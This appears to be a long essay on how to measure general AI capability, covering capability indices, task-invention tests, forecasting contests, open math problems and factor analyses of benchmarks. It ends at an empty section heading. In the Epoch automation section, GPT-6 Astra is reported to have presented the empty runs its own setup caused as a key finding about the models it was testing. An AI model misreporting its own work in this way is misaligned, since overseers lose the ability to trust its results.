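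A question about an obscure beetle might rate 4 for knowledge of natural science and 0 for logical reasoning, while a puzzle about who is lying might rate the reverse. A model that averages 70% on a benchmark containing both kinds of question could be failing mostly at either kind, and its results at each level show which. If it correctly answers 90% of the questions rated 2 for reasoning, 50% of those rated 3 and 10% of those rated 4, its reasoning ability is around level 3.

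The ratings can also be used to predict whether a system will succeed on a given question. A program called an assessor learns from the system's past results how its success depends on the levels, then estimates its chance of answering a new question correctly. *General Scales* reports high predictive power on new questions, including ones from tasks and benchmarks that the assessor had not seen. A benchmark average is much less useful for this because it gives the same forecast for every question.

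Good predictions are evidence that the levels capture something real about the questions, which a high score on one benchmark can't show. They don't establish that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, because an assessor could predict almost as well using levels that were merely in the right order. The ratings in *Scales++* also stop at 5, so they can't distinguish between questions above that level, although the scales are meant to have no upper limit.

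The levels in *General Scales* are not specific to any population, human or artificial. Removing all the weak models from the data wouldn't change a question's rating, but it could change a benchmark's estimated difficulty in the ECI. Romero and colleagues tie the levels to the human population by redefining them.

People have still shaped the scales. *General Scales* looks for capabilities that are "meaningful for humans", so that readers can understand an explanation of where a system fails. This is sensible, but an AI system could have a strength or weakness that matches none of the 18 scales. The language model that rates the questions also learned from human text, so it may misjudge those that are hard for reasons people seldom write about.

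### The people who choose the benchmarks

None of these methods needs a human baseline. The ECI compares each model with other AI models instead. Romero and colleagues' objection that such a population changes too fast partly applies, since new results change old scores and Epoch may later choose new anchors. But an ECI score is more stable than a percentile. Adding a hundred weak models would raise o3's percentile but should hardly change its position between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI scale.

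The ECI also partly removes the need for a fixed task set. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, and Epoch can add a new benchmark once enough models have been tested on both it and some of the old ones. The scale therefore continues after models master a benchmark, unlike the ARC-AGI scores, which start again with each version. But most of the individual benchmarks are still fixed lists, and developers can train for them. Epoch acknowledges that this inflates some scores, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do it more.

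Experts are still involved earlier, when the benchmarks are created. Mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, and somebody had to supply the answers for every other benchmark. Epoch then decides which benchmarks to include, preferring those that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same.

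They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Negotiation, teaching and nursing are harder to turn into questions with a score between 0 and 1, so few people have made benchmarks for them. If those skills had as many tests as mathematics does, the models might rank differently.

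## Tests whose tasks are not fixed in advance

The ECI can take in new benchmarks, but most of them are fixed lists of questions, and developers can train for a list even when its makers keep it secret. Testers can avoid this by inventing the tasks after the system is finished, or by using problems that nobody has solved yet.

### The open challenge

Lindahl, in *A Robust Definition for Human-Level AGI*, leaves the choice of tasks open. Under this definition, a system reaches human level once people can no longer devise any benchmark on which they reliably outperform it. Similarly, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for "regular humans" but hard for AI.

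Lindahl likes this definition because it doesn't require defining human intelligence or building a perfect benchmark. It depends only on whether anyone can produce a test that people win. But a claim about every possible test is much easier to refute than to confirm. One test that people win refutes it, while even a thousand failed attempts to find one don't show that the next will fail.

Failed attempts to find a test that people win are still evidence that such tests are rare. If people would win a share $q$ of the tests that testers think of, the chance that they win none of $n$ tests is $(1-q)^n$. For $q=1\%$ and $n=300$, that is about 5%, so after 300 failures $q$ is probably below 1%. This calculation treats the tests as random draws, but testers tend to have the same ideas. It also only suggests that $q$ is small, while the definition requires $q$ to be zero.

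Allowing no benchmark on which people outperform the AI is a harsh requirement. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) mentions that AI forecasting agents can't always read web pages that people can read, especially pages that rely on JavaScript. A benchmark made of such pages would disqualify a system that was better than everyone at mathematics, medicine and law. Testers could agree to ignore trivial human advantages, but somebody would have to decide which ones are trivial.

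Lindahl doesn't say which humans have to win, either. If virologists can win one test and interpreters another, the definition becomes the best-per-task standard, limited to tests that people can devise. Chollet's "regular humans" is a lower standard, but it is easy to misjudge how hard regular people will find a task. In the same post, ARC Prize predicted that a smart person would score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 without training, but the average participant later solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted.

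Lindahl also runs a website that records how long AI systems took to match people on each major benchmark after its release. The trend seemed to reach zero in about 2025, but people were still far ahead of the leading models when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. The delay has shrunk. A model passed 85% about five years after the release of the first ARC test, within sixteen months of the second and, with the adapted setup, within about six months of the third. But even a delay of one month would mean that people could still devise a test on which they beat AI systems. People could still do so in November 2026, when none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

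### An examiner who invents the work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge makes up the tasks on the spot. The test-taker, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. The judge then designs several days of work. For example, the test-taker might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. An AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

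Ng objects that any fixed test set covers only a small part of intelligence, in addition to the risk that developers tune their models to it. A judge who can choose any job can look for weaknesses that a fixed set doesn't test. The judge in Turing's original game has the same freedom, but can be fooled by behaviour that wouldn't help a program do a job such as running a call centre. Ng notes that imitating human typing errors helped programs to fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's game.

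The training period is useful because it tests whether a system can learn a job, not only whether it already knows one. But one job is a small sample, and Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system must pass. If a system could do 80% of remote jobs as well as a skilled person, it would pass a test on one randomly chosen job four times in five, but it would pass ten in a row only about 11% of the time. Ten tests of three days each would take a judge a month, and the professionals used for comparison would need time too.

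Judges will also differ in how hard they try to find a weakness. If one system has to answer phones and another prepare a company's tax return, their results can't be compared. A panel could set the same new jobs for every system in a given month, which would make that month's ranking fairer. The test would still need skilled people to design the work, judge it and supply the standard, even though its tasks aren't fixed.

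### Questions that events settle

Forecasting contests need far fewer people to supply answers. Nobody yet knows what a barrel of oil will cost in three months, for example, so nobody can leak the answer or train a model on it.

AI systems in these contests have improved quickly. On 5 September 2026, they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. The bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and Telling the Future compares such wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests.

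*FutureEval* is a stricter comparison because Metaculus picks the professionals for their records. On a yes-or-no question, if the bots' team gave probability $b$ to what actually happened and the professionals' team gave it $p$, the bots' score is

$$100\,\ln\frac{b}{p}$$

Zero means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for each season in which ten professionals faced the best bots:

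| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 61%. They would score −0.26 if the bots still gave it 50% and the professionals gave it 50.13%. The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better ($p=0.935$). Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

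On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds a near tie between AI models and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. Together, the results are good evidence that the best AI systems are about level with the best people at forecasting events a few months away.

Forecasting contests are weaker evidence about long-range and conditional forecasting. A contest that lasts four months can't test predictions about the next ten years. Conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock-market crash, are hard to settle because only one of the two futures happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that researchers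 are preparing a new comparison.

People still have to word the questions and interpret the scores. Anyone can earn a perfect record by predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) therefore argues that forecasters can only be compared with one another, and that the results mean something in absolute terms only if the comparison includes groups we already understand, such as ordinary members of the public or CIA analysts.

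People's opinions can also enter these tests as data. Half the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar sites, and most of its forecasters see the current market price or crowd estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that someone who just submitted that price would score 70.9 on these questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price but 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, so most of their apparent skill on these questions came from the market.

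### Problems nobody has solved

Open mathematical problems have no expert answer to match, so errors in an answer key can't lower the score of a system that is better than the experts. A computer can often check the solution.

Paul Erdős posed the best-known example in 1946. Among $n$ points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Evenly spaced points on a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. A rescaled grid does slightly better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could improve much on that, and that the number of pairs would grow no faster than $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ increases.

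OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many values of $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. OpenAI hadn't built the model specifically for mathematics, and gave it this problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems. The Decoder reports that nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof. The GitHub user plby has since published *Erdos90*, a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

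Erdős problems vary greatly in difficulty, so a count of solved problems means little on its own. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom considered important and difficult, chosen from the 652 still unsolved on his website. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and must submit a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000.

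The Lean requirement removes the human examiner but makes the task harder. The original unit distance proof was 18 pages, whereas the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that mathematicians could cite. A model might therefore solve a problem but score zero because it failed to write the proof in Lean.

Few subjects have an automatic checker like Lean. *UQ* (Nie and Liu, 2025) tests models on unsolved questions that people asked because they wanted the answers. Automated validators screen the models' answers, but people still have to check whether those that pass are right. In 2025, the best model passed the screening on only 15% of questions.

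Even in mathematics, the definition of an open problem depends on people, because it is a problem that no person has solved. That can be because it is hard or because few people have tried. Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems attracted little attention and later proved easy. Others stayed open partly because people expected the wrong answer. For example, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, most mathematicians expected a grid to be essentially the best arrangement in the unit distance problem.

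For the same reason, open problems don't show what score would count as human-level. A system that solves one has done something no person had done, so a system that fails has done no worse than people have. GPT-6 Astra's 3% could be far above what a good mathematician would score on the same budget, but nobody has made that comparison.

### Comparing what progress costs

A test can also use a single problem whose solutions can always be improved. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a set level of text prediction fastest on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

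METR used the speedrun to introduce the expenditure horizon in July 2026. This is the budget at which an AI agent and human workers would make equal progress. Agents tend to find cheap improvements quickly and then run out of ideas, so they do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. If an agent achieves a speed-up of $s(x)$ per cent for $x$ dollars, and people need $c$ dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the amount $x^*$ at which

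$$s(x^*)=\frac{x^*}{c}$$

To estimate $c$, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who recalled spending about 142 hours on six changes that together gave a 9.8% speed-up. It also had a language model estimate the work behind other changes, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1% of speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave each agent up to $10,000, which they spent mostly on computing for experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 one of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. METR tested no newer models, and The Decoder points out that they could change the findings.

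Unlike METR's time horizon, this measure gives credit for partial progress and counts the cost of computing. METR (2026) explains in a separate note that a horizon based on human effort would predict an agent's results on new tasks if it stayed the same from task to task. But the expenditure horizon is very sensitive to the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
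|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed cost tenfold makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long. GPT-5.5 leads in the first row and trails in the other two, although METR describes the ranking as roughly preserved. Multiplying all the human times by the same factor could never change the order of models on METR's time horizon, so in this respect the newer measure depends more on people.

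The expenditure horizon will also stop working if agents no longer fall behind humans on large budgets, because the two curves will not cross. METR suggests that researchers could then report how much agents spend on each 1% of progress. That figure needs no human baseline, and researchers could already report it.

### Comparing scores from different dates

All these tests become harder to read over time, because a change in a score can come from the tasks instead of the system. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made their forecasts in July 2024 and never changed them. Dominus traced the fall to the formula:

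$$\text{score}=100\left(1-\sqrt{C+a}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the forecaster's average squared error minus the market's on the same questions, and $C$ is the market's average squared error over the whole question pool. The superforecasters' $a$ stayed at −0.0173, but $C$ rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as the pool changed, which lowered everyone's score. Since $C$ is the same for everyone, the ranking on any one day is unaffected. But a reader who compared the best AI system's 76.6 in August with the superforecasters' 80.3 in April would wrongly conclude that the humans were still ahead.

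Open problems have the opposite difficulty, since they drop out of the test once someone solves them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Future models may have been trained on the solutions, so Epoch suggests comparing all models on the remaining problems. This comparison is fair, but it would cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 3% to zero, because both problems it solved in the official run would be removed.

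Nobody knows how the remaining problems rank in difficulty. Item response theory can't estimate this, because every system scores zero on all of them. One might be solvable on a budget of $1,000, and another might need a new branch of mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which describes a related collection of open problems, says that nobody can tell in advance which ones require new theory. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) partly avoids this by adding 110 problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and now have solutions. Researchers know these can be solved, but can use them to test only models that haven't seen the answers.

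The best remedy for AI systems is to keep old models and run them on each new set of tasks, so that results from different dates can be compared. Testers can't keep people unchanged in this way. Professional forecasters already use AI for research, as Hindustan Times reports, so the professionals who face the bots in 2027 will probably forecast better than those of 2024. If the gap between professionals and bots stays near zero, neither side may have improved, or both may have improved a great deal.

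## Whether general capability is one quantity

An AGI Score, a log-perplexity and an ECI value each describe a system with one number. Using them to measure general capability assumes that systems can be ranked from less to more capable. That assumption causes no problem when one system beats another at everything. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 80 in planning, B scores 60 and 30, and C scores 30 and 70. A comes first however a tester weights the two skills, but the order of B and C depends on the weights. C beats B by 50 to 45 if the skills count equally, and B beats C by 52.5 to 40 if mathematics counts three times as much as planning. Three papers from early 2026 argue, on different grounds, that there is no correct ranking in cases like B and C.

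### People as specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people aren't general, so a system that matched them wouldn't be general either. Evolution made people good at what their survival required, such as walking, seeing and planning. People mistake those abilities for generality because they rarely notice what they can't do.

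Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Programs on ordinary computers play far better than he does, and writing one is no longer particularly hard. They conclude that humans as a species are bad at chess, and that Carlsen is good at it only compared with other people.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain, like a computer, is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

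The reply is right about testing, because an ability that someone has only without time limits won't affect their score. A person with pencil and paper could follow a chess program's instructions by hand, but at one step a second, a move that takes a computer a billion steps would take them about 32 years.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that general systems are impractical, because a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that tasks have little in common. Suppose ten jobs each take 20 weeks to learn, including 15 weeks of learning to read. Someone could learn all ten in 65 weeks instead of 200, because they would learn to read only once. A specialist who spent all 65 weeks on one job would probably still be better at it. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect specialists to do best at their own task,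 but a weaker reason to think that broad competence is out of reach.

One proposal is to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. Testers would measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. But someone would still have to decide which tasks are important and how to weight them, for example whether learning medicine quickly and law slowly is better than the reverse.

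### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the "linear model", on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight the many goals and environments. If one model of general intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another, about equally plausible, will always give a very different result.

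They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange": far better than people at some things, far worse at others, and prone to mistakes few people would make. They also think AI is unlikely ever to have roughly human abilities across the board, because its design and history are so unlike ours.

One of their examples is that changes to a picture that people can't see can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Experiments found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice, though critics had already taken the mistakes as proof that such programs understand nothing. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

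Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure at one task doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't show broad ability. The first point is a problem for Lindahl's open challenge, in which a single test that people reliably win is enough to deny that a system is at human level. The second applies to any test with only one kind of task, including ARC-AGI.

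A system's defenders may excuse every failure as strangeness. One strange error means little, but a system that fails 40% of the easy tasks in a broad sample is unreliable, whatever the cause. Testers would have to count failures over a stated set of tasks, so they would still have to choose how to weight those tasks.

The argument from arbitrary weights doesn't affect every comparison. Two plausible models of general intelligence would both rank A above B and C, and would disagree only about how B compares with C. How often real systems are like B and C depends on how strongly abilities are correlated across systems, which researchers can measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that these correlations are weak.

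### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

*The Relativity of AGI* tries to settle the matter with mathematics. It treats "this system is an AGI" as an incomplete statement until someone specifies a family of tasks, the probability $\mu$ of each task, a scoring rule and a budget of time and computing. The system then has to meet nine requirements, which include learning, transfer between tasks and staying within constraints. The requirement of breadth is

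$$P_{\tau\sim\mu}\big(\text{score on task }\tau\ \ge\ \theta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

For example, with $\theta=70\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, a system must score at least 70% on at least 95% of tasks, with each task weighted by its probability.

The paper's central theorem is that a system can be an AGI under one set of task probabilities and not under another. To prove it, the author gives all the probability to one task that the system does well, then to one that it does badly, and sets the pass marks between the two scores. The result is correct but extreme, since a single task can't test generality. It doesn't show that any real system would count as an AGI under one broad set of tasks and not under another.

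Another theorem is supposed to show that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can make a system lose its status, but its proof has to shift more than $\delta$ of the probability to a task that the system fails. If $\delta$ is 5% and a system fails on 1% of tasks, no shift of less than 4 percentage points can make it miss the requirement. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only for a system already exactly at the limit, and that is true of any pass mark.

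The paper also proves that if an opponent may choose the probabilities after seeing the system, the system's average score can fall to its score on its worst task. It concludes that no system can be an AGI under all probabilities. This follows only if every system does badly on some task, because a system that scores at least 90% on every task in the family averages at least 90% under any probabilities. That assumption is reasonable for the family of all computable environments, which includes, for each agent, an environment that never gives a reward once the agent takes its most likely first action. The assumption needn't hold for a list of useful tasks.

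The theorem on robustness contains a mistake. Under the theorem, a system can't be robust if changes to the tasks, such as rewording, hurt its performance on any share of them. But the requirement for robustness allows exceptions on up to a share $\delta$ of tasks. If $\delta$ is 5% and rewording hurts a system on 1% of tasks, the system still meets the requirement. The proof works only when $\delta$ is zero.

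A theorem on transfer concerns the expected gap between a system's average score on $n$ practice tasks and its average on new tasks from the same source:

$$\text{expected gap}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

Here $I$ measures how much the trained system depends on the particular practice tasks it was given. If $I=50$ and $n=10{,}000$, the gap between results on practice tasks and new tasks is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the formula, a smaller $I$ means a smaller gap, which contradicts the paper's inference that practice results are a poor guide to new tasks when $I$ is small.

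The paper's most ambitious claim is that no program can reliably certify an AGI from its code, so an AI can't verify that its own improved successor is an AGI. The claim relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem depends on some programs running forever, but the paper's definition limits each system to a budget. If every run has to stop and the list of tasks is finite, an examiner can in principle run the system on every task and count the passes.

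In practice an examiner would test a sample of tasks. The paper argues that no finite sample can decide the question for every possible $\mu$, but this matters only for systems near the pass mark. With a 5% limit on failures, a sample of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks easily separates a system that fails 10% of tasks from one that should pass, because the first will fail about 100 and the second will average at most 50 failures.

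The paper is still right that a claim about general capability is incomplete without a list of tasks and how much each counts. It therefore calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive category errors, but a forecaster can correct the error by naming a test.

### No Free Lunch in three bits

Goldfeder et al. and *The Relativity of AGI* both use the No Free Lunch theorem, which is associated with David Wolpert and William Macready. According to the theorem, every learning method has the same average performance if all possible problems count equally.

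To see why, suppose a learner sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to guess the third. All eight possible sequences are equally likely. One method, "same again", repeats the last bit it saw. Another, "switch", guesses the opposite.

| Bits seen | Possible sequences | "Same again" guesses | "Switch" guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 010, 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 0 | 1 |
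| 11 | 110, 111 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the first two bits are, two sequences remain, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Any method of guessing the third bit, whether "same again", "switch" or something cleverer, is therefore right for exactly four of the eight sequences.

If all sequences count equally, then even after a thousand zeros in a row, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the sequence that ends in 0 and the one that ends in 1 have the same weight. Counting sequences this way therefore means assuming that the past is no guide to the future, which everyday experience contradicts.

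The theorem no longer applies once some sequences are more likely than others. Suppose 000 and 111 each have a probability of 30%, and the other six share the remaining 40% equally. "Same again" is then right 73% of the time and "switch" 27%, so "same again" is better on average. But if 010 and 101 are the sequences with 30% each, the two figures are reversed.

The choice of probabilities therefore determines which learner scores higher, just as the choice of task weights does in a benchmark. Legg and Hutter, for example, give simpler environments higher probabilities, but how simple an environment is depends on the choice of reference machine.

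The theorem is a good argument against defining general intelligence as success at all possible tasks counted equally, but none of the main proposals defines it that way. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system could be good at everything computable. However, a scale can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

### How much one number explains

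Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human abilities are only loosely connected. Most evidence from mental tests points the other way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people's scores on different tests were positively correlated, and reports that a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance.

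To see what such a percentage means, suppose a battery has $K$ tests and every pair of tests correlates at $r$. The largest component then accounts for this share of the variance:

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With five unrelated tests, the share is 20%, because each test contributes a fifth. If every pair correlates at 0.875, it is 90%.

Krakauer found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75%.

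An early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors rather than one, corresponding to comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the earlier analysis covered only 29 models, and its factors weren't independent. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with predicting text.

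| Analysis | Models | Tests | Factors | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | Tasks from the HELM benchmark | 3 | 33% of the variance that the tests have in common |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 65.6% of all variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of all variance |
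| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of all variance |

A single general factor, even a large one, rarely explains all the correlations among test scores. Ilić and Gignac found that a model with only a general factor fitted their data poorly, and they had to add a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports a single general factor, but some benchmarks were correlated beyond what it explained, apparently because they require accurate recall of facts.

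*DEPART* (2026), a study of models' performance in different languages, provides the clearest evidence against treating general capability as one quantity. On tests of language understanding, differences between models accounted for two-thirds of the variance, and a model that was strong on one test tended to be strong on another. On reasoning tests, however, models that were good at mathematics did not tend to be good at common sense or at working out what a pronoun refers to.

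A large general factor also leaves more room for disagreement than one might expect. If scores on two benchmarks follow bell curves and correlate at $r$, the chance that they put a random pair of models in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The average correlation between benchmarks in Krakauer's data is 0.82. At that correlation, two benchmarks would rank about 19% of model pairs in opposite orders.

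### Why models may improve together

Steady improvement over time could explain much of the general factor in AI. Krakauer points out that companies design each model to improve on earlier ones, so later models are better at everything. Two unrelated skills would correlate across such a sample if both improved every year. In the same way, shoe size correlates strongly with spelling among children aged 5 to 15, because older children have bigger feet and have spent longer at school. Among children of the same age, the correlation nearly disappears.

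Models also resemble each other more than randomly chosen people do. Most learn from overlapping internet text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. If one company finds better mathematics data and better programming data in the same year, its next model will improve at both, even though neither skill helped the other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adds that the popular benchmarks may be measuring the same thing. A factor analysis can't detect an ability that none of the tests requires.

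The correlation between tests also depends on how much the sampled models differ in general ability. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus a strength or weakness specific to that test, and the specific part has a standard deviation of 3 points. If general ability had a standard deviation of 10 points in a sample of old and new models, any two tests would correlate at $100/(100+9)$, or 0.92. If that standard deviation were only 2 points among the best current models, the correlation would be $4/(4+9)$, or 0.31. General ability would contribute to scores in the same way in both groups, but the best models would differ so little in it that their specific strengths would largely determine their order.

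Krakauer's breakdown by period is consistent with this, although the samples are tiny:

| Period | Models | Share of the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the final drop to the arrival of models specialised in reasoning, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. The first row is even weaker evidence, because with three models the largest component accounts for at least half of the variance even if the scores are random.

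A general factor also doesn't need to have a single cause. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, suggested that each mental test draws on many small abilities, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though there is no general ability.

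This is less of a problem for a scale than for a theory of intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define generality as average performance over a range of tasks, a definition that doesn't require a hidden property causing that performance. A consumer price index is useful in the same way, although no single price determines all the others. But an index depends on which items it includes. Dhar and colleagues show that models rank differently on ARC-AGI than on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer.

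### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

In Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work, one number failed to predict another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports how well six models did tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65%.

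A model may score 65% by meeting the easier criteria, so the score doesn't mean that it is 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing, and it presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

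In November, Hong tested their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as its predecessor and 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Astra had matched Fable 5.2's record score on the ECI. If the October and November results are comparable, OpenAI's update raised its model's ECI score but not its average score on Epoch's work.

This is what Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect, but a defender of the index has reasonable replies. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks. If November's had about as many, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The graders also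 work at one organisation, and another employer might want different things from a chart.

Another explanation open to the defender, that Fable 5.2 is simply the more capable model and the index missed it, is unlikely given other results. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2. On a benchmark of legal work, GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and Fable 5.2's score on Agents' Last Exam left out 9 of the 122 tasks. Even so, each model seems to be clearly better at some kind of professional work.

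The difference may depend on how fully a task states what the user wants. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user meant. The legal assignments come with detailed briefs, whereas many of Epoch's tasks require a model to infer a house style or decide which finding matters. If this explanation is right, the index averages the two models' results fairly but is a poor guide to which one to use.

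Fable 5.2 is uneven as well. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls it "almost" an AGI, by the standard of being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But it also finds that the model is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

### Results that would count for each side

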